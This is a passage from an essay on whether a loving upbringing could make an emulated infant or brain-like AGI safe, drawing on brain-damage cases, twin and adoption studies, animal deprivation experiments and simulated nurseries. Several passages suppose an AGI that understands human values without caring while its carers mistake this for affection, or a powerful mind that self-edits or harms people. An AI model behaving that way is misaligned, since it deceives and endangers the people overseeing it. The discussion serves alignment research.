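Byrnes's social instincts are the social part of what this account calls innate drives. He calls the formula somewhat oversimplified, and readers could mistake the plus sign to mean that extra love can make up for missing instincts. He thinks both are necessary. He guesses that a loving human family would provide the right life experience for an AGI that already had the instincts, though he doubts that only a family could. He suspects that children learn a lot by watching people. If so, an AGI might learn much of what it needs from videos played at high speed.

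In a long debate with Byrnes, Scott Viteri argued instead that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and procedure would matter more than the hardware and the learning algorithm. He imagined an AI whose training resembled a human childhood in every relevant way. He thinks few kinds of mind work well, so competition will push capable minds towards the same concepts, and he thinks values are built out of concepts. He even expects that octopuses who had invented modern AI would have fairly human values, because they would have needed large-scale cooperation to invent it.

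Byrnes objected that a mind needs a humanlike nature to have a humanlike childhood. Children play together because their own brains make them want to. He described an AI that wanders around a family's house until it finds a chess board, then plays against itself for ten years. It shares a child's surroundings without having a child's experiences. An AI that learned only to predict what it saw and heard wouldn't have a child's experiences either. It would learn that other people say "I'm hungry" when they are hungry, but it would have no reason to say so itself.

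Viteri conceded that programmers have to build something in, but thought they could intervene only lightly, mainly by shaping how the AI interacts with its surroundings. Part of the dispute is about words, since Viteri counts the training procedure as nurture, while Byrnes counts it as nature that a child is born finding some things rewarding.

Byrnes and Viteri nearly agree about the case that matters most here. Byrnes described an AI that ran the same algorithms as a child's brain, in a human body and a loving family. Viteri accepted this as a central example of what he meant and wished Byrnes luck in building it in time. Viteri's argument about competition is also less reassuring than it seems, because he expects AI to become smart before it becomes wise and thinks it could kill people in between.

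### Early brain damage in good homes

Byrnes also asked Viteri to imagine an exact copy of a sociopath's brain growing up in a loving family, and predicted that the result would be a sociopath. Nobody can run that experiment, but neurologists have studied people whose prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, was damaged very early in life.

Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues (2009), in *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex*, retell the oldest well-documented case, that of J.P., who was born in 1912 to respectable parents. By the age of three he was wandering more than a mile from home without any fear of getting lost. He had average intelligence and elaborate manners, but other children strongly disliked him. He later stole cars for joyrides and could not keep a job for more than a few months. When he was a young man, a surgeon opened his skull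 and found no cortex where the right frontal lobe should have been. The case is a poor test of what a good home can do, because his father had responded to the wandering with severe whippings.

Anderson's group at the University of Iowa published two better cases in 1999. One was a woman who was run over by a vehicle at 15 months. She seemed to recover within days, and nobody noticed anything wrong until she was three, when punishment had little effect on her. By 14 she needed to be placed in the first of several treatment centres. She stole, lied constantly and attacked people, and when she had a baby she was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The other was a man who had a frontal tumour removed at three months. He reached his early milestones on time and had only mild trouble when he started school. After high school he ran up large debts, stole, threatened people and sometimes assaulted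 them.

Both had normal intelligence and came from stable, middle-class homes with college-educated parents who gave them a great deal of time. Both had siblings who grew up normally, which makes it hard to blame the home. In a card game where some decks pay well at first but lose money over time, healthy players learn to avoid those decks, and their palms begin to sweat before they pick a risky card. These two did neither, although a sudden loud noise made them sweat as much as anyone. On moral dilemmas, they reasoned mostly about how to avoid punishment, which is normal at about age ten.

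The best evidence that a good upbringing depends on certain brain structures is the contrast between people injured in infancy and people injured as adults. The Iowa group had studied more than 25 people with similar damage from adulthood. Those patients made bad decisions, but they generally did not steal or attack people, and in a laboratory they could still explain what someone ought to do. The two patients injured in infancy could not explain this, and the researchers suggested that they had never learned it, despite years of instruction and good example.

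Later work supports the same pattern. *Arrested development* (Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues, 2014) found that damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex during development made people's moral judgments more self-interested. People whose damage occurred in adulthood still rejected selfish rule-breaking at normal rates. One person with early damage thought it would be fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss, according to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*.

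The 2009 study by Anderson and his colleagues included every patient in the Iowa registry who met their criteria, seven people who had suffered prefrontal damage between gestation and age five. Six had severe social impairments, and five of those six had generally normal intelligence. None of the three adults could live independently. A comparison group of seven people with early damage elsewhere in the brain did not show this combination.

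The sample was small, and the clinician who rated the patients knew the purpose of the study. People who recover well may also be less likely to appear in a hospital's registry. The seventh patient, a nine-year-old girl, was doing fairly well despite severe damage to part of her right frontal lobe. A woman with milder damage was severely impaired, so nobody could have predicted the outcome from the size of the injury. The girl had surgery at age five, the latest of the group, which may have helped.

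Still, the cases show that a good home can fail when a fairly small part of the brain is missing, even if intelligence survives. An emulation's faults might be quite different from a wound. They could be spread thinly through the whole brain, or they could resemble a malformation, where tissue grows wrongly from the start. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes a 14-year-old boy whose neurological and psychiatric problems stemmed from such a malformation. A simulated brain that grew with a mistake in its rules may be more like his brain than like an injured one.

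The Iowa patients are much less useful as a model of a dangerous superintelligence, because they acted on impulse, hid their misdeeds badly and couldn't plan their own lives. The argument from infant brains depends on a mind that lacks conscience but can still pursue a goal for years.

### Callous children and their twins

Psychologists use the term "callous-unemotional traits" for low empathy, lack of remorse and shallow emotion in children. When children with conduct problems have these traits, the problems are likely to be severe and lasting. The traits also resemble features of adult psychopathy.

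Twins help to separate the influence of genes from that of the home. Identical twins share all their genes and ordinary twins about half of those that vary, while both kinds usually grow up together. Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026), in *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits*, used parents' ratings of 13,486 British seven-year-olds. The ratings correlated at 0.65 for identical twins and 0.37 for ordinary ones. A rough calculation gives

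genes: 2 × (0.65 − 0.37) = 0.56
shared home: 2 × 0.37 − 0.65 = 0.09
everything else: 1 − 0.65 = 0.35

The full model put genes at 0.59, the shared home at 0.07 and everything else at 0.34. The last figure covers whatever else makes twins in one home differ, including accidents, different friends and errors in the ratings. In a second sample, of 598 pairs of American twins from poorer neighbourhoods, the model put genes at 0.51 and showed no effect of the shared home.

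*Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (Takahashi, Pease and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern in 8,958 British twin pairs followed from age 7 to 16. Genes accounted for 76.5% of the differences in the children's starting levels of these traits, but only 43.6% of the differences in how those levels then changed. Experience may therefore influence a child's later level more than the starting level.

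*Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* lists a better-known earlier finding that the heritability of antisocial behaviour is 0.81 when it occurs with callous traits and 0.30 when it doesn't. The two estimates are far apart, but their uncertainty ranges overlap (0.50 to 1.12 and −0.10 to 0.70).

Parents matter more than heritability estimates might seem to imply. Heritability measures how much genes explain the differences among the children in a sample. Nearly all the children in these studies had enough food, heard speech and had an adult who looked after them. A study can't measure how much children need something that every home in it provides, and research on severely deprived children gives very different results.

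For the same reason, twin studies can't detect machinery that everybody has. Genes that give every child the capacity for attachment add nothing to heritability, because they don't make one child different from another. Twin studies therefore can't test Yudkowsky's claim directly, though they do show that ordinary variation in the machinery affects how callous a child is. The Iowa cases show what can happen when part of that machinery is missing.

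One weakness of the twin method is that it assumes parents don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. Viding, Price and colleagues (2013), in *Genetics of Callous-Unemotional Behavior in Children*, note that twin studies routinely put the heritability of this behavior above 50%, and that researchers can now estimate genetic influence from the DNA of unrelated people without the twin method's assumptions.

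In an American study of 561 adoptive families, researchers recorded whether the biological mothers had histories of severe antisocial behaviour and observed the adoptive mothers with the children at 18 months. Children of the more antisocial biological mothers showed more callous behaviour at 27 months, though they had little or no contact with those mothers. Frequent praise and encouragement from the adoptive mother weakened this link, so a good home helped children at higher inherited risk. Because the children were only two, the study can't show how long the protection lasted.

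Tomlinson and colleagues add that callousness may have more than one origin. In both of their samples, experiences that twins did not share mattered more among anxious children, and in the larger sample genes also mattered less. This fits the idea that some children become callous in response to maltreatment, although the study did not measure maltreatment. Tomlinson and colleagues also report that training parents helps callous children with conduct problems, but does not bring their behaviour into the normal range.

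An accurate infant emulation would inherit its donor's disposition, and the builders could learn very little about it from a newborn's behaviour. Good parenting would improve the odds of a good mind but not guarantee one. Ordinary parents face the same uncertainty, but each of their children is born with a different disposition. If builders made a thousand copies of one scan, all of them would start with the same disposition and share any flaws in it.

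### Wolves and chimpanzees in the family

Byrnes argues that love is not enough, citing people who raise a wolf or a chimpanzee from birth with affection and firm boundaries. He says these stories often end with serious injuries. In one well-known case in 2009, Travis, a 14-year-old chimpanzee who had lived with people in Connecticut since he was very young, mauled his owner's friend, who lost both hands and her sight. But the news covers such attacks and not uneventful households, so these cases don't show how often this kind of upbringing fails.

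Experiments are more informative about what a human home can and can't teach. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in an infant chimpanzee called Gua and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son Donald. Gua learned to use a spoon, and at first she responded to spoken requests better than he did, but she never learned to speak. Keith and Catherine Hayes later raised a chimpanzee called Viki from soon after birth, and after years of training she could say about four words, none clearly. A chimpanzee evidently learns a lot in a human home, but what it learns also depends on its species.

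Hungarian researchers raised wolf pups and dog puppies by hand and later gave them food they couldn't get at. The dogs soon looked back at their human companion, while the wolves mostly kept trying on their own. Yet in later Swedish experiments, hand-raised wolves clearly preferred a familiar person to a stranger. Human care had led the wolves to bond with people but had not made them behave like dogs.

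Breeding experiments are better at separating the effects of inheritance from those of upbringing. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes on a farm in Siberia, choosing the tamest of each generation as parents. Within a few decades, many of the descendants sought out people and wagged their tails at them, while foxes from unselected lines living in similar cages did not. Selective breeding had changed how the foxes responded to people without any improvement in how they were raised.

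None of this is much evidence against an accurate infant emulation, which would have a human's innate nature just as Gua had a chimpanzee's. It is more relevant to brain-like AGI. Wolves share our basic mammalian brain structures and live in family groups as we do, but a wolf still doesn't grow up like a dog in the same home. A brain-like AGI might have much less in common with its carers than a wolf does.

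### Which artificial infants would a good home help?

Yudkowsky's objection mostly doesn't apply to an accurate infant emulation, because the emulation would have the same brain machinery as a child. Byrnes distinguishes an easy argument for safety from a hard one. The easy argument applies if an AI falls within the human range in every respect, because its builders could then predict how it would turn out by looking at people. Otherwise they would need the hard argument, which requires understanding exactly how innate drives and experience combine to produce moral feelings, and nobody understands that. He expects real brain-like AGIs to need the hard argument. The easy one could work for an accurate emulation raised in a good enough home, at least while its life still resembled a human childhood. But the emulation would then have the same chance of turning out badly as a human child.

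An inaccurate emulation is harder to judge, because a home can compensate for some faults but not others. Children who lose the language areas of the left half of the brain early often learn to speak much better than adults with the same damage. The Iowa group thought their own patients recovered less well than such children, even with devoted parents and later treatment. If that is right, builders can't assume a young brain will adapt to whatever they get wrong. In an infant or a grown emulation, errors in the circuits that respond to other people may be among the worst, because a loving home would have to work through those circuits.

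The objection fully applies to a brain-like AGI without social drives. More patience or affection from its carers would not give it those drives. Like a sociopath, it could understand what people value without caring about it, and its carers might mistake that understanding for affection.

A brain-like AGI would probably have some social drives. Byrnes suggests, using figures meant only as an illustration, that researchers might realistically come to understand a fifth of the relevant brain circuits and that these might explain most human social behaviour. Even if those figures were right, nobody yet knows which circuits an upbringing depends on, and the missing ones might include those that make a child care about its parents' disapproval.

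## What happens when the brain is sound but the environment is not?

An accurate emulation of an infant brain would start with everything a brain needs to benefit from a good home. Its builders would still have to provide that home, and even a sound brain can develop badly if its surroundings lack something it needs. Much of the evidence for this comes from animals that researchers deliberately deprived and from children whom the Romanian state neglected.

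### Sensitive periods

In the early 1960s, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye shut in each of several young kittens, opened it two or three months later, and recorded from cells in the visual cortex. In a normal cat, most of these cells respond to both eyes. In the deprived kittens, only 1 of 84 cells responded to the eye that had been closed. The kittens behaved as if blind when they could use only that eye, because their cortex had stopped responding to it.

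The damage depended on timing. A kitten becomes vulnerable quite suddenly, around the fourth week after birth, and the vulnerability fades by about the end of the third month. Near the peak, closing an eye for three or four days is enough to change the cortex. Closing an adult cat's eye for more than a year has no detectable effect on the cortex. A limited window like this is called a sensitive period. Humans have one for vision too, so surgeons try to remove a dense cataract from a baby's eye within the first couple of months.

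Closing both eyes did less damage to the cortex than closing one. Many cells still responded to light, though often abnormally. The usual explanation is that the two eyes compete for cells, and an active eye takes over those that an idle one would have kept. Senses can also compete. In people blind from birth, the visual cortex comes to respond to touch and sound. A simulated nursery with excellent graphics but crude touch might therefore distort a brain in ways that a uniformly crude one would not.

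Kittens also need to act on what they see. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a small carousel, where one kitten walked and its movements carried the other around in a basket. Both saw much the same things. Only the walkers learned to judge depth, although the passengers caught up after a couple of days of walking freely. An emulated infant would likewise need a body that it controls, so a recording of somebody else's childhood would not be enough.

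### Monkeys without company

The psychologist Harry Harlow deprived infant rhesus monkeys of company instead of sight. He first gave infants two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. They clung to the cloth mother for most of the day even when only the wire one gave milk, so feeding did not explain their attachment. But many monkeys raised with cloth mothers grew up unable to mate or look after young.

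Harlow's group then kept newborn monkeys in closed steel chambers where they saw no other monkey for three, six or twelve months. The three-month group came out in shock, and one monkey refused to eat and died, but the survivors soon learned to play with others. Monkeys isolated for six months mostly huddled and rocked. Those isolated for a year did not defend themselves when normal monkeys attacked them, so the researchers stopped putting them together. Yet the isolated monkeys later did fairly well on tests of learning, so isolation had damaged their social behaviour much more than their ability to solve problems.

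In 1971 Harlow and Stephen Suomi reported that monkeys isolated for six months recovered most of their normal behaviour after living for several months with monkeys half their age. The damage had looked permanent for some years before that. Monkeys of their own age had attacked them, but the younger ones clung to them instead. Recovery can therefore depend on finding the right companions, and Harlow's group tried several treatments before finding one that worked.

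### The Bucharest trial

Scientists cannot ethically isolate human infants, but Romania did something close to it under Nicolae Ceaușescu. The state restricted abortion and contraception, and families who could not support their children left huge numbers of them in institutions. *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* reports that such institutions often have many children per carer, rigid schedules, and long periods when the children are alone.

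In 2001 American researchers and Romanian colleagues began the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, the only randomised trial ever to compare foster care with institutional care. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the team recruited 136 children from six institutions, aged 6 to 31 months (22 on average), leaving out any with genetic syndromes, fetal alcohol syndrome or abnormally large or small heads. They drew names from a hat to assign each child to a foster family or to the usual care. They also followed 72 children of the same ages who lived with their own families.

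Random assignment matters because adoptive parents may choose the healthiest or most responsive infants, so any later advantage could come from that choice rather than from the family's care. Bucharest had very little foster care, so the researchers recruited, trained and paid foster parents. They ran the network until the children were four and a half, when local government took over.

The table gives the average cognitive scores. The first two rows come from the project's early results, published in *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues, 2007) and summarised by NEJM Clinician. The last row comes from *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) and is based on tests of 95 of the original children and 40 from the comparison group. Only scores within a row are comparable,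 because the tests changed as the children grew.

| Age | Assigned to usual care | Assigned to foster care | Never in an institution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42 months | 77.1 | 85.7 | 103.4 |
| 54 months | 73.3 | 81.0 | 109.3 |
| 18 years | 64.7 | 73.5 | 94.8 |

At 18, nearly fourteen years after the trial ended, the foster group was about 9 points ahead. Gains from early education programmes often fade, so this effect is unusually durable. But foster care closed less than a third of the gap between the children assigned to usual care and those who had never lived in an institution. Some of that gap may have causes other than institutional care, such as poor nutrition or prenatal care, because children were not abandoned at random.

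The 9 points probably understate the benefit of growing up in a family. The researchers had a policy of not interfering when a child assigned to usual care had the chance to leave the institution, and many left. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age 12, the institutionalised children had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in institutions. The sample was also small, and five of the young adults were too impaired to take the test.

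The most useful result for anyone designing a nursery is that children's relationships with their carers statistically accounted for much of the effect on IQ at 18. The researchers filmed each child with a preferred carer at 30 and 42 months and rated how sensitive, stimulating, warm, emotionally flat and detached the carer was. Differences in these ratings accounted for 49% of the effect, and the security of the child's attachment at 42 months accounted for 71%. The two figures overlap and can't be added, and they depend on a statistical model as well as on random assignment. Height, weight, head size, motor development and the hormonal response to stress did not account for a significant part. Humphreys and colleagues could not rule out better food or schools, but they think the relationship with a carer probably produced the effect.

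The effect of age at placement was less clear than the kitten experiments might suggest. *Alternatives for Abandoned Children* (Zeanah, Humphreys and colleagues, 2017) concluded that children placed earlier gained more. At 42 months, those placed by the age of two had gained more, but at 54 months the difference was no longer significant. At age 18, each extra month before placement was associated with an IQ about 0.8 points lower, a borderline result that explained 6% of the variation. These figures don't show a particular age after which children could no longer recover.

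Staying in one home seems to have mattered as well. Of the foster children, 20 kept the same foster family until they were 18 and 28 moved at least once. The children with stable placements did best, but this is weaker evidence than the random draw because low IQ may make a placement more likely to break down. MDedge, covering a 2023 synthesis of the project's data, reported that the effect of stability was largest in adolescence, when some benefits of early placement had faded. Builders would therefore take a risk if they gave an infant excellent care for its first two years and then handed it over to cheaper care.

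### Adopted in England

The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed children whom British families adopted from Romania in the early 1990s, after Ceaușescu fell. *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) reports on 165 of them and on 52 children adopted within the UK who had not suffered deprivation. The Romanian children were between 2 weeks and 43 months old when they arrived. All but 21 came from institutions, where they were often malnourished and confined to cots with hardly any toys. Their new homes were mostly prosperous and stable, and only one adoption broke down.

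The date of the revolution largely determined how long each child had spent in an institution, although nobody assigned the children at random. The researchers assessed them at 6, 11 and 15, and between 22 and 25, when about three-quarters still took part. They split the Romanian adoptees into two groups at six months of deprivation because earlier work had found that risk jumped just beyond six months.

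The 67 children below that line did about as well as the British adoptees on most measures at most ages. The 98 above it had three kinds of problem that persisted into adulthood:

- inattention and overactivity
- difficulties resembling autism, especially in communication
- disinhibited social engagement, which means being too friendly or intrusive with strangers

*The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* counts 26 Romanian adoptees with marked autistic features in childhood.

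The outcome for intelligence was better. At six, far more of the children with long deprivation had an IQ below 80 than the British adoptees, but by their early twenties the difference had disappeared. The Bucharest study found no such recovery. One likely reason is that the deprived children in the English study moved permanently into advantaged families, while most of the Bucharest foster children changed homes at least once. The English study also used a shorter test and counted people who scored below a cutoff, so it could have missed smaller deficits.

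Anxiety and depression appeared late. At six, the groups hardly differed in emotional problems, but by their early twenties, adoptees with long deprivation had three to four times the rate of the others. *Why does early childhood deprivation increase the risk for depression and anxiety* attributes much of this to early developmental problems that led to unemployment and poor friendships, which then led to distress. As young adults, 36% of the long-deprivation group were unemployed, compared with 14% of the British adoptees, and 43% had made significant use of mental health services between ages 15 and 23, compared with about 10%. An emulated child judged healthy at six could therefore still develop serious emotional problems by adulthood.

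Even so, 15 of the adoptees with long deprivation, about a fifth, had none of these problems at any age. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that genes contributed to their resilience. Copies of one infant would all share whatever resilience or fragility the donor had.

The deprivation also affected brain size. Scans in young adulthood showed that 67 of the Romanian adoptees had a total brain volume 8.6% smaller than that of 21 British adoptees, and longer deprivation was associated with smaller brains.

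The study can't show whether the harm came from missing a sensitive period or built up month by month. Most of the children who lived in institutions had entered them soon after birth, so the ones who stayed longest were also the oldest when they left. The study may also understate the harm, because by some estimates 40% of the children in these institutions died each winter, and the survivors may have been unusually hardy.

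### Harm to the child and danger to others

Most of this damage fell on the adoptees themselves. Parents of adoptees who had endured long deprivation reported more conduct problems (dishonesty, fighting and defiance) in young adulthood than parents of British adoptees did, but the groups did not differ when the adoptees rated themselves. The adoptees may have concealed or failed to notice their own behaviour, or parents who knew about the orphanages may have been quicker to see trouble. Either way, the pattern is much weaker than for anxiety, attention or social behaviour.

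Other evidence makes deprivation look somewhat more dangerous. According to *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, the early researcher Goldfarb emphasised aggression in institutionalised children. Some of Harlow's isolated monkeys attacked infants, which normal monkeys rarely do, and some of the females abused or killed their own young. In 1989 the American psychologist Cathy Spatz Widom checked court records of child abuse and neglect against later arrests. About 16% of the physically abused children were later arrested for a violent offence, compared with 12% of the neglected ones and 8% of a matched group. The great majority of neglected children had no such arrest, and neglect may explain only part of the increase because their families probably differed in many other ways.

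The English study comes closest to the case that worries people, a mind that recovers intellectually but not socially. Its results are mildly reassuring, because people with ordinary intelligence and lasting social problems were not usually aggressive. But a group of 72 is too small to provide much evidence about rare, serious violence, and these people had only the strength and opportunities of ordinary citizens.

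Disinhibited social engagement, in which a child treats strangers as friends, might be the most dangerous symptom in a machine. Such a child mainly endangers itself, because somebody may exploit it. If a powerful emulation were equally trusting, people who exploited it could use it against others, even if it had no malice.

### The objection from behaviour genetics

Behaviour geneticists have good grounds for doubting that upbringing matters so much. In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues pooled half a century of twin studies, covering more than 14 million pairs of twins. On average, genes accounted for 49% of the differences between people, and the environment that twins share accounted for 17%. For adult personality, the shared home often explains almost none of the difference. If parents who read to their children every night and parents who never do raise similar adults, the builders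 of an emulated infant might not need to worry much about the environment they give it.

The twin studies are sound, but a cause can be devastating and still account for almost none of the differences in a population, provided it is rare. Suppose that growing up in an institution costs a child 30 IQ points, roughly the gap in Bucharest at 18, and that a fraction p of children grow up in one. The institutions then add

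p × (1 − p) × 30²

to the variance in IQ, which is ordinarily about 15² = 225. If one child in a thousand lives in an institution, the addition is 0.9, or 0.4% of the total. If half of all children do, it is 225, or half of the total. The institution does exactly the same thing to each child in both populations.

In 1992, the psychologist Sandra Scarr gave the usual way of reconciling the two bodies of evidence. She argued that differences between families have little effect on development unless a family falls outside the normal range. The psychologist Diana Baumrind replied that many homes within Scarr's range are not good enough. They disagreed about how wide the safe range is, but both thought that children need care.

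The neuroscientist William Greenough offered a biological reason for such a boundary. He called some brain development "experience-expectant", meaning that it relies on experiences that nearly every member of the species has had, such as patterned light or the sound of speech. Genes did not have to evolve to specify those parts of the brain fully, because experience reliably completed their development. Almost any home supplies enough of these experiences, so differences between homes matter little for this kind of development, but an environment that lacks one of them can cause severe damage.

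Byrnes generally expects adults to settle into habits that suit their disposition and current environment, whatever their childhood was like. He makes an exception for extreme cases such as the Romanian orphanages, and he warns that an AGI's childhood may be very far outside the human range. A simulated childhood could be this extreme without any cruelty if its builders left out something so universal that nobody had ever needed to list it.

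An emulated infant with a good robot body, living with a family at normal speed, might well be within that range. A simulated crib with a scripted mother, even one with excellent toys, would be more like the institutions.

### What a simulated nursery has to supply

A simulated crib with a scripted mother already exists. In *SEDRo*, Pothula, Mondol and colleagues (2020) describe a virtual world they were building at the University of Texas at Arlington to give learning programs the experiences of a human infant, from the womb to twelve months. They meant it for testing such programs, and nobody has put an emulated infant in it.

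SEDRo simulates the body as well as the room. The learning program acts as the brain, receiving sensations and sending commands to 53 motors a hundred times a second. The simulated body has 2,110 touch sensors, compared with about 17,000 touch-sensitive nerve fibres in a single human hand. The sensors are packed most densely on the face, lips and hands, and each detects only whether something is touching it. Each eye has a sharp central view 8 degrees wide and a blurred one of 100 degrees. The simulation provides no rewards, so if the infant eats, the program receives a number for the amount of food in the infant's stomach and has to work out whether that is good.

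A child's early experiences come in a set order. In the womb there is nothing to see, but the fetus can learn to suck its thumb and turn over. For the first three months after birth, the baby is short-sighted and can't move around, so what it sees is simpler and steadier. It gradually becomes strong enough to crawl and then walk. So a rich environment has to withhold experiences as well as provide them, on a schedule that matches the brain's development.

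Pothula and colleagues plan to check progress with experiments from developmental psychology. Babies look longer at things that surprise them, so researchers can test what a baby expects before it can talk. If the program misses a milestone, researchers can replay the relevant experiences. A team raising an emulated infant could use the same method to find what its nursery lacks, at least for abilities that psychologists already know how to test.

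The simulated mother is the weak point of the environment. For each scene, Pothula and colleagues pick an interaction from the psychological literature, write a script and record actors with motion-capture cameras. The mother can then speak to the infant on a fixed schedule and play a recorded response when it coos or touches a toy. The researchers call it "intractable" to program a mother for every situation. They stop at twelve months partly because, in their view, conversation before that age is mostly one-way.

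Scripting a carer's responses fails because the script would need too many entries. Suppose an infant can do 20 things that call for different responses, and a good response depends on the last five things it did. The script then needs 20⁵, or 3.2 million, entries. Real carers also consider whether the baby slept, what frightened it yesterday and whether it is teasing.

Very young babies may notice when a response isn't meant for them. In the 1980s Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen had mothers and babies of about two months play together over a live video link. They then showed each baby a recording of its mother from a few minutes earlier. She was as cheerful as before but no longer responding to the baby, and the babies became puzzled or upset and looked away. Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. If it holds, a mother who acts on a schedule could cause problems long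 before the infant's first words, and SEDRo's first year may be less one-sided than its designers assume. The designers note that infants can learn language from a live tutor but not from a recording of the same lessons.

Other projects each solve part of the problem, but none offers a whole childhood. Japanese researchers have simulated a fetus whose movements become organised through touch. The iCub, a robot modelled on a small child, has a physical body, so people can care for it in person, but such robots are expensive. MIMo, from a group in Frankfurt, gives programs a virtual toddler's body with sight, touch and balance, but does not include a social world. BabyX, from Mark Sagar's laboratory in Auckland, is an animated infant that watches and listens to a human through a camera and microphone.

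Speech also no longer has to be scripted, because a language model can hold an open-ended conversation and remember what the child said last week. A mother built on one could respond to far more situations than a library of recordings could. She would still need to hold, feed and comfort the child, with the right timing, for years. Nobody knows whether an infant would form a secure attachment to her, and any fault in the model would affect the only parent the infant had.

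### Carers on a different clock

Pothula and colleagues suggest that real people could look after the infant through virtual reality. That would supply responsive care, but the infant's mind might run much faster than its caregivers' minds. Byrnes estimates that computer chips operate about ten million times as fast as neurons. Even if engineers were ten thousand times worse than the brain at doing its work in parallel, the mind would still run a thousand times as fast as a brain, and twenty years of life would take about a week. He stresses that the real figure could be much lower or higher. Such a speed-up is more plausible for brain-like AGI than for an emulation that simulates every neuron, since an early emulation might run slower than a biological brain.

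People can't speed up to match. Suppose the infant needs 10,000 hours of live contact in those twenty years, which is only about 82 minutes a day. With carers working in shifts around the clock, that takes about 417 days. If the mind slows to human speed for the contact and runs s times faster for the rest of its childhood, which lasts about 175,300 hours in all, the total in hours is

T = 10,000 + 165,300 / s

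At ten times human speed this comes to about three years. At a hundred times it is 486 days, at a thousand times it is 424, and at a million times it is still 417. Beyond a certain point, faster hardware saves almost no time as long as the human contact stays. Cutting the contact would shorten a childhood at a thousand times human speed from 424 days to a week. Byrnes expects this to put careful teams at a strong disadvantage against teams that have convinced themselves, rightly or wrongly, that contact is unnecessary. The disadvantage grows if a team needs many attempts.

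Byrnes suggests doing some of the AGI's contact with people in parallel. Ten copies could each talk to a different person for an hour, and the programmers could then merge the synapse changes from all ten. That way, 10,000 hours of contact would take 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. Byrnes thinks the AGI might learn nearly as much as from ten conversations in a row, especially if the parallel ones covered different topics.

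Merging copies of a brain seems more promising for teaching facts than for raising an infant. Engineers already train ordinary neural networks by combining updates from many copies, but this works best when each copy has changed only a little. A developing brain also grows and prunes connections, so after an hour two copies may no longer have matching synapses to merge. Relationships also develop over time. A child learns to trust someone who came back yesterday and the day before, and it isn't clear what it would learn from ten people who all came for the first time at once. Merging might make its experience similar to that of a child with many changing carers in an institution.

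The worst outcome would come from not slowing the mind down at all. If an infant ran a thousand times faster than its carers, it would wait more than eight hours for someone who took 30 seconds to answer its cry. A three-second sentence would last 50 minutes, with the pitch of the voice far too low to hear. If the carers went to bed for eight hours, the infant would be alone for eleven months. Six months, the point beyond which the English study found lasting harm, would pass in about four hours and twenty minutes of the carers' time. Devoted carers could severely neglect an infant in a single afternoon without seeing any sign of it.

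Pausing the infant whenever nobody is available would keep it from ever experiencing time alone. But the builders would have to accept a slower schedule, and pausing for every absence would remove the short separations through which ordinary children learn that people return.

Another remedy is company that runs at the same speed, such as other emulated infants. Harlow found that monkeys raised without mothers did much better if they could play with others of their age. In 1945, six orphans aged about three arrived in England from the Theresienstadt concentration camp, where they had lived together since infancy with hardly any stable adult care. Anna Freud and Sophie Dann, who described their first year in England, found them wild and hostile to adults but fiercely attached to one another, and upset if anyone tried to separate them. They learned English and came to accept their new carers.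 Six children prove little, and they had adults to teach them a language, so a group of emulated infants would still need an adult among them.

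## Would a well-raised mind stay safe once it had power?

Suppose the builders copy a healthy infant's brain accurately, raise the child at human speed among people who love it, and end up with a kind and sensible adult. Adults like that are usually harmless, but they also usually have about as much power as their neighbours. Soon after growing up, an emulated adult could run a thousand times faster than anyone else, or work alongside thousands of copies of itself.

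### Two arguments for safety

In Byrnes's formula, social instincts and life experience together produce a prosocial AGI. Builders who provided both would still need a reason to believe that the result was safe, and the two available are Byrnes's easy and hard arguments.

The easy argument predicts the mind's behaviour from how humans have behaved, so it works only if the mind is within the human range in every respect. For any other mind, builders need the hard argument, which explains how drives and experience produce morals. Byrnes compares this explanation to a textbook that nobody has written. Builders could also test the mind in a sealed environment or inspect its workings, but he doubts that this would be enough on its own.

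"In every respect" is a strict condition, and a powerful emulation could break it in several ways:

- It could run much faster than a person. At a thousand times human speed, it would have nearly three years to think between one day's news and the next.
- It could work with thousands of copies that shared its memories and its blind spots.
- Engineers could add neurons. Byrnes imagines an AGI with ten times as many as would fit in a human brain.
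- It could edit its own mind directly, whereas people have to make do with drugs, therapy and habit.
- It could have a status that no human has had, such as being a company's property while running a country's power grid.

Greater intelligence might not make a mind kinder. Byrnes sees no obvious link between intelligence and kindness in people. He contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, who seems to have been good as well as brilliant, with William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later promoted racist theories about intelligence. Even if a clear link existed in humans, Byrnes would hesitate to extend it to minds far outside the human range.

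Some departures from the range are surely harmless, such as running an emulation 10% faster than a person. But builders can't use the easy argument to judge how far is too far, and they could rely on it less and less as they gave an emulation more power.

### Adult life can undo a childhood

The engineers who train an ordinary AI system can choose everything it learns from, but a brain-like AGI would keep learning for as long as it ran. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes divides this learning into two processes. One updates beliefs. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, for instance, doesn't give anyone a new desire. The other updates desires, as when someone tries an activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. Both continue throughout life, so experience in adulthood can change desires learned in childhood.

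Grown children sometimes move to a distant city and take up habits and beliefs their parents never encouraged. Byrnes therefore starts by assuming that an AGI's childhood hardly matters in the long run.

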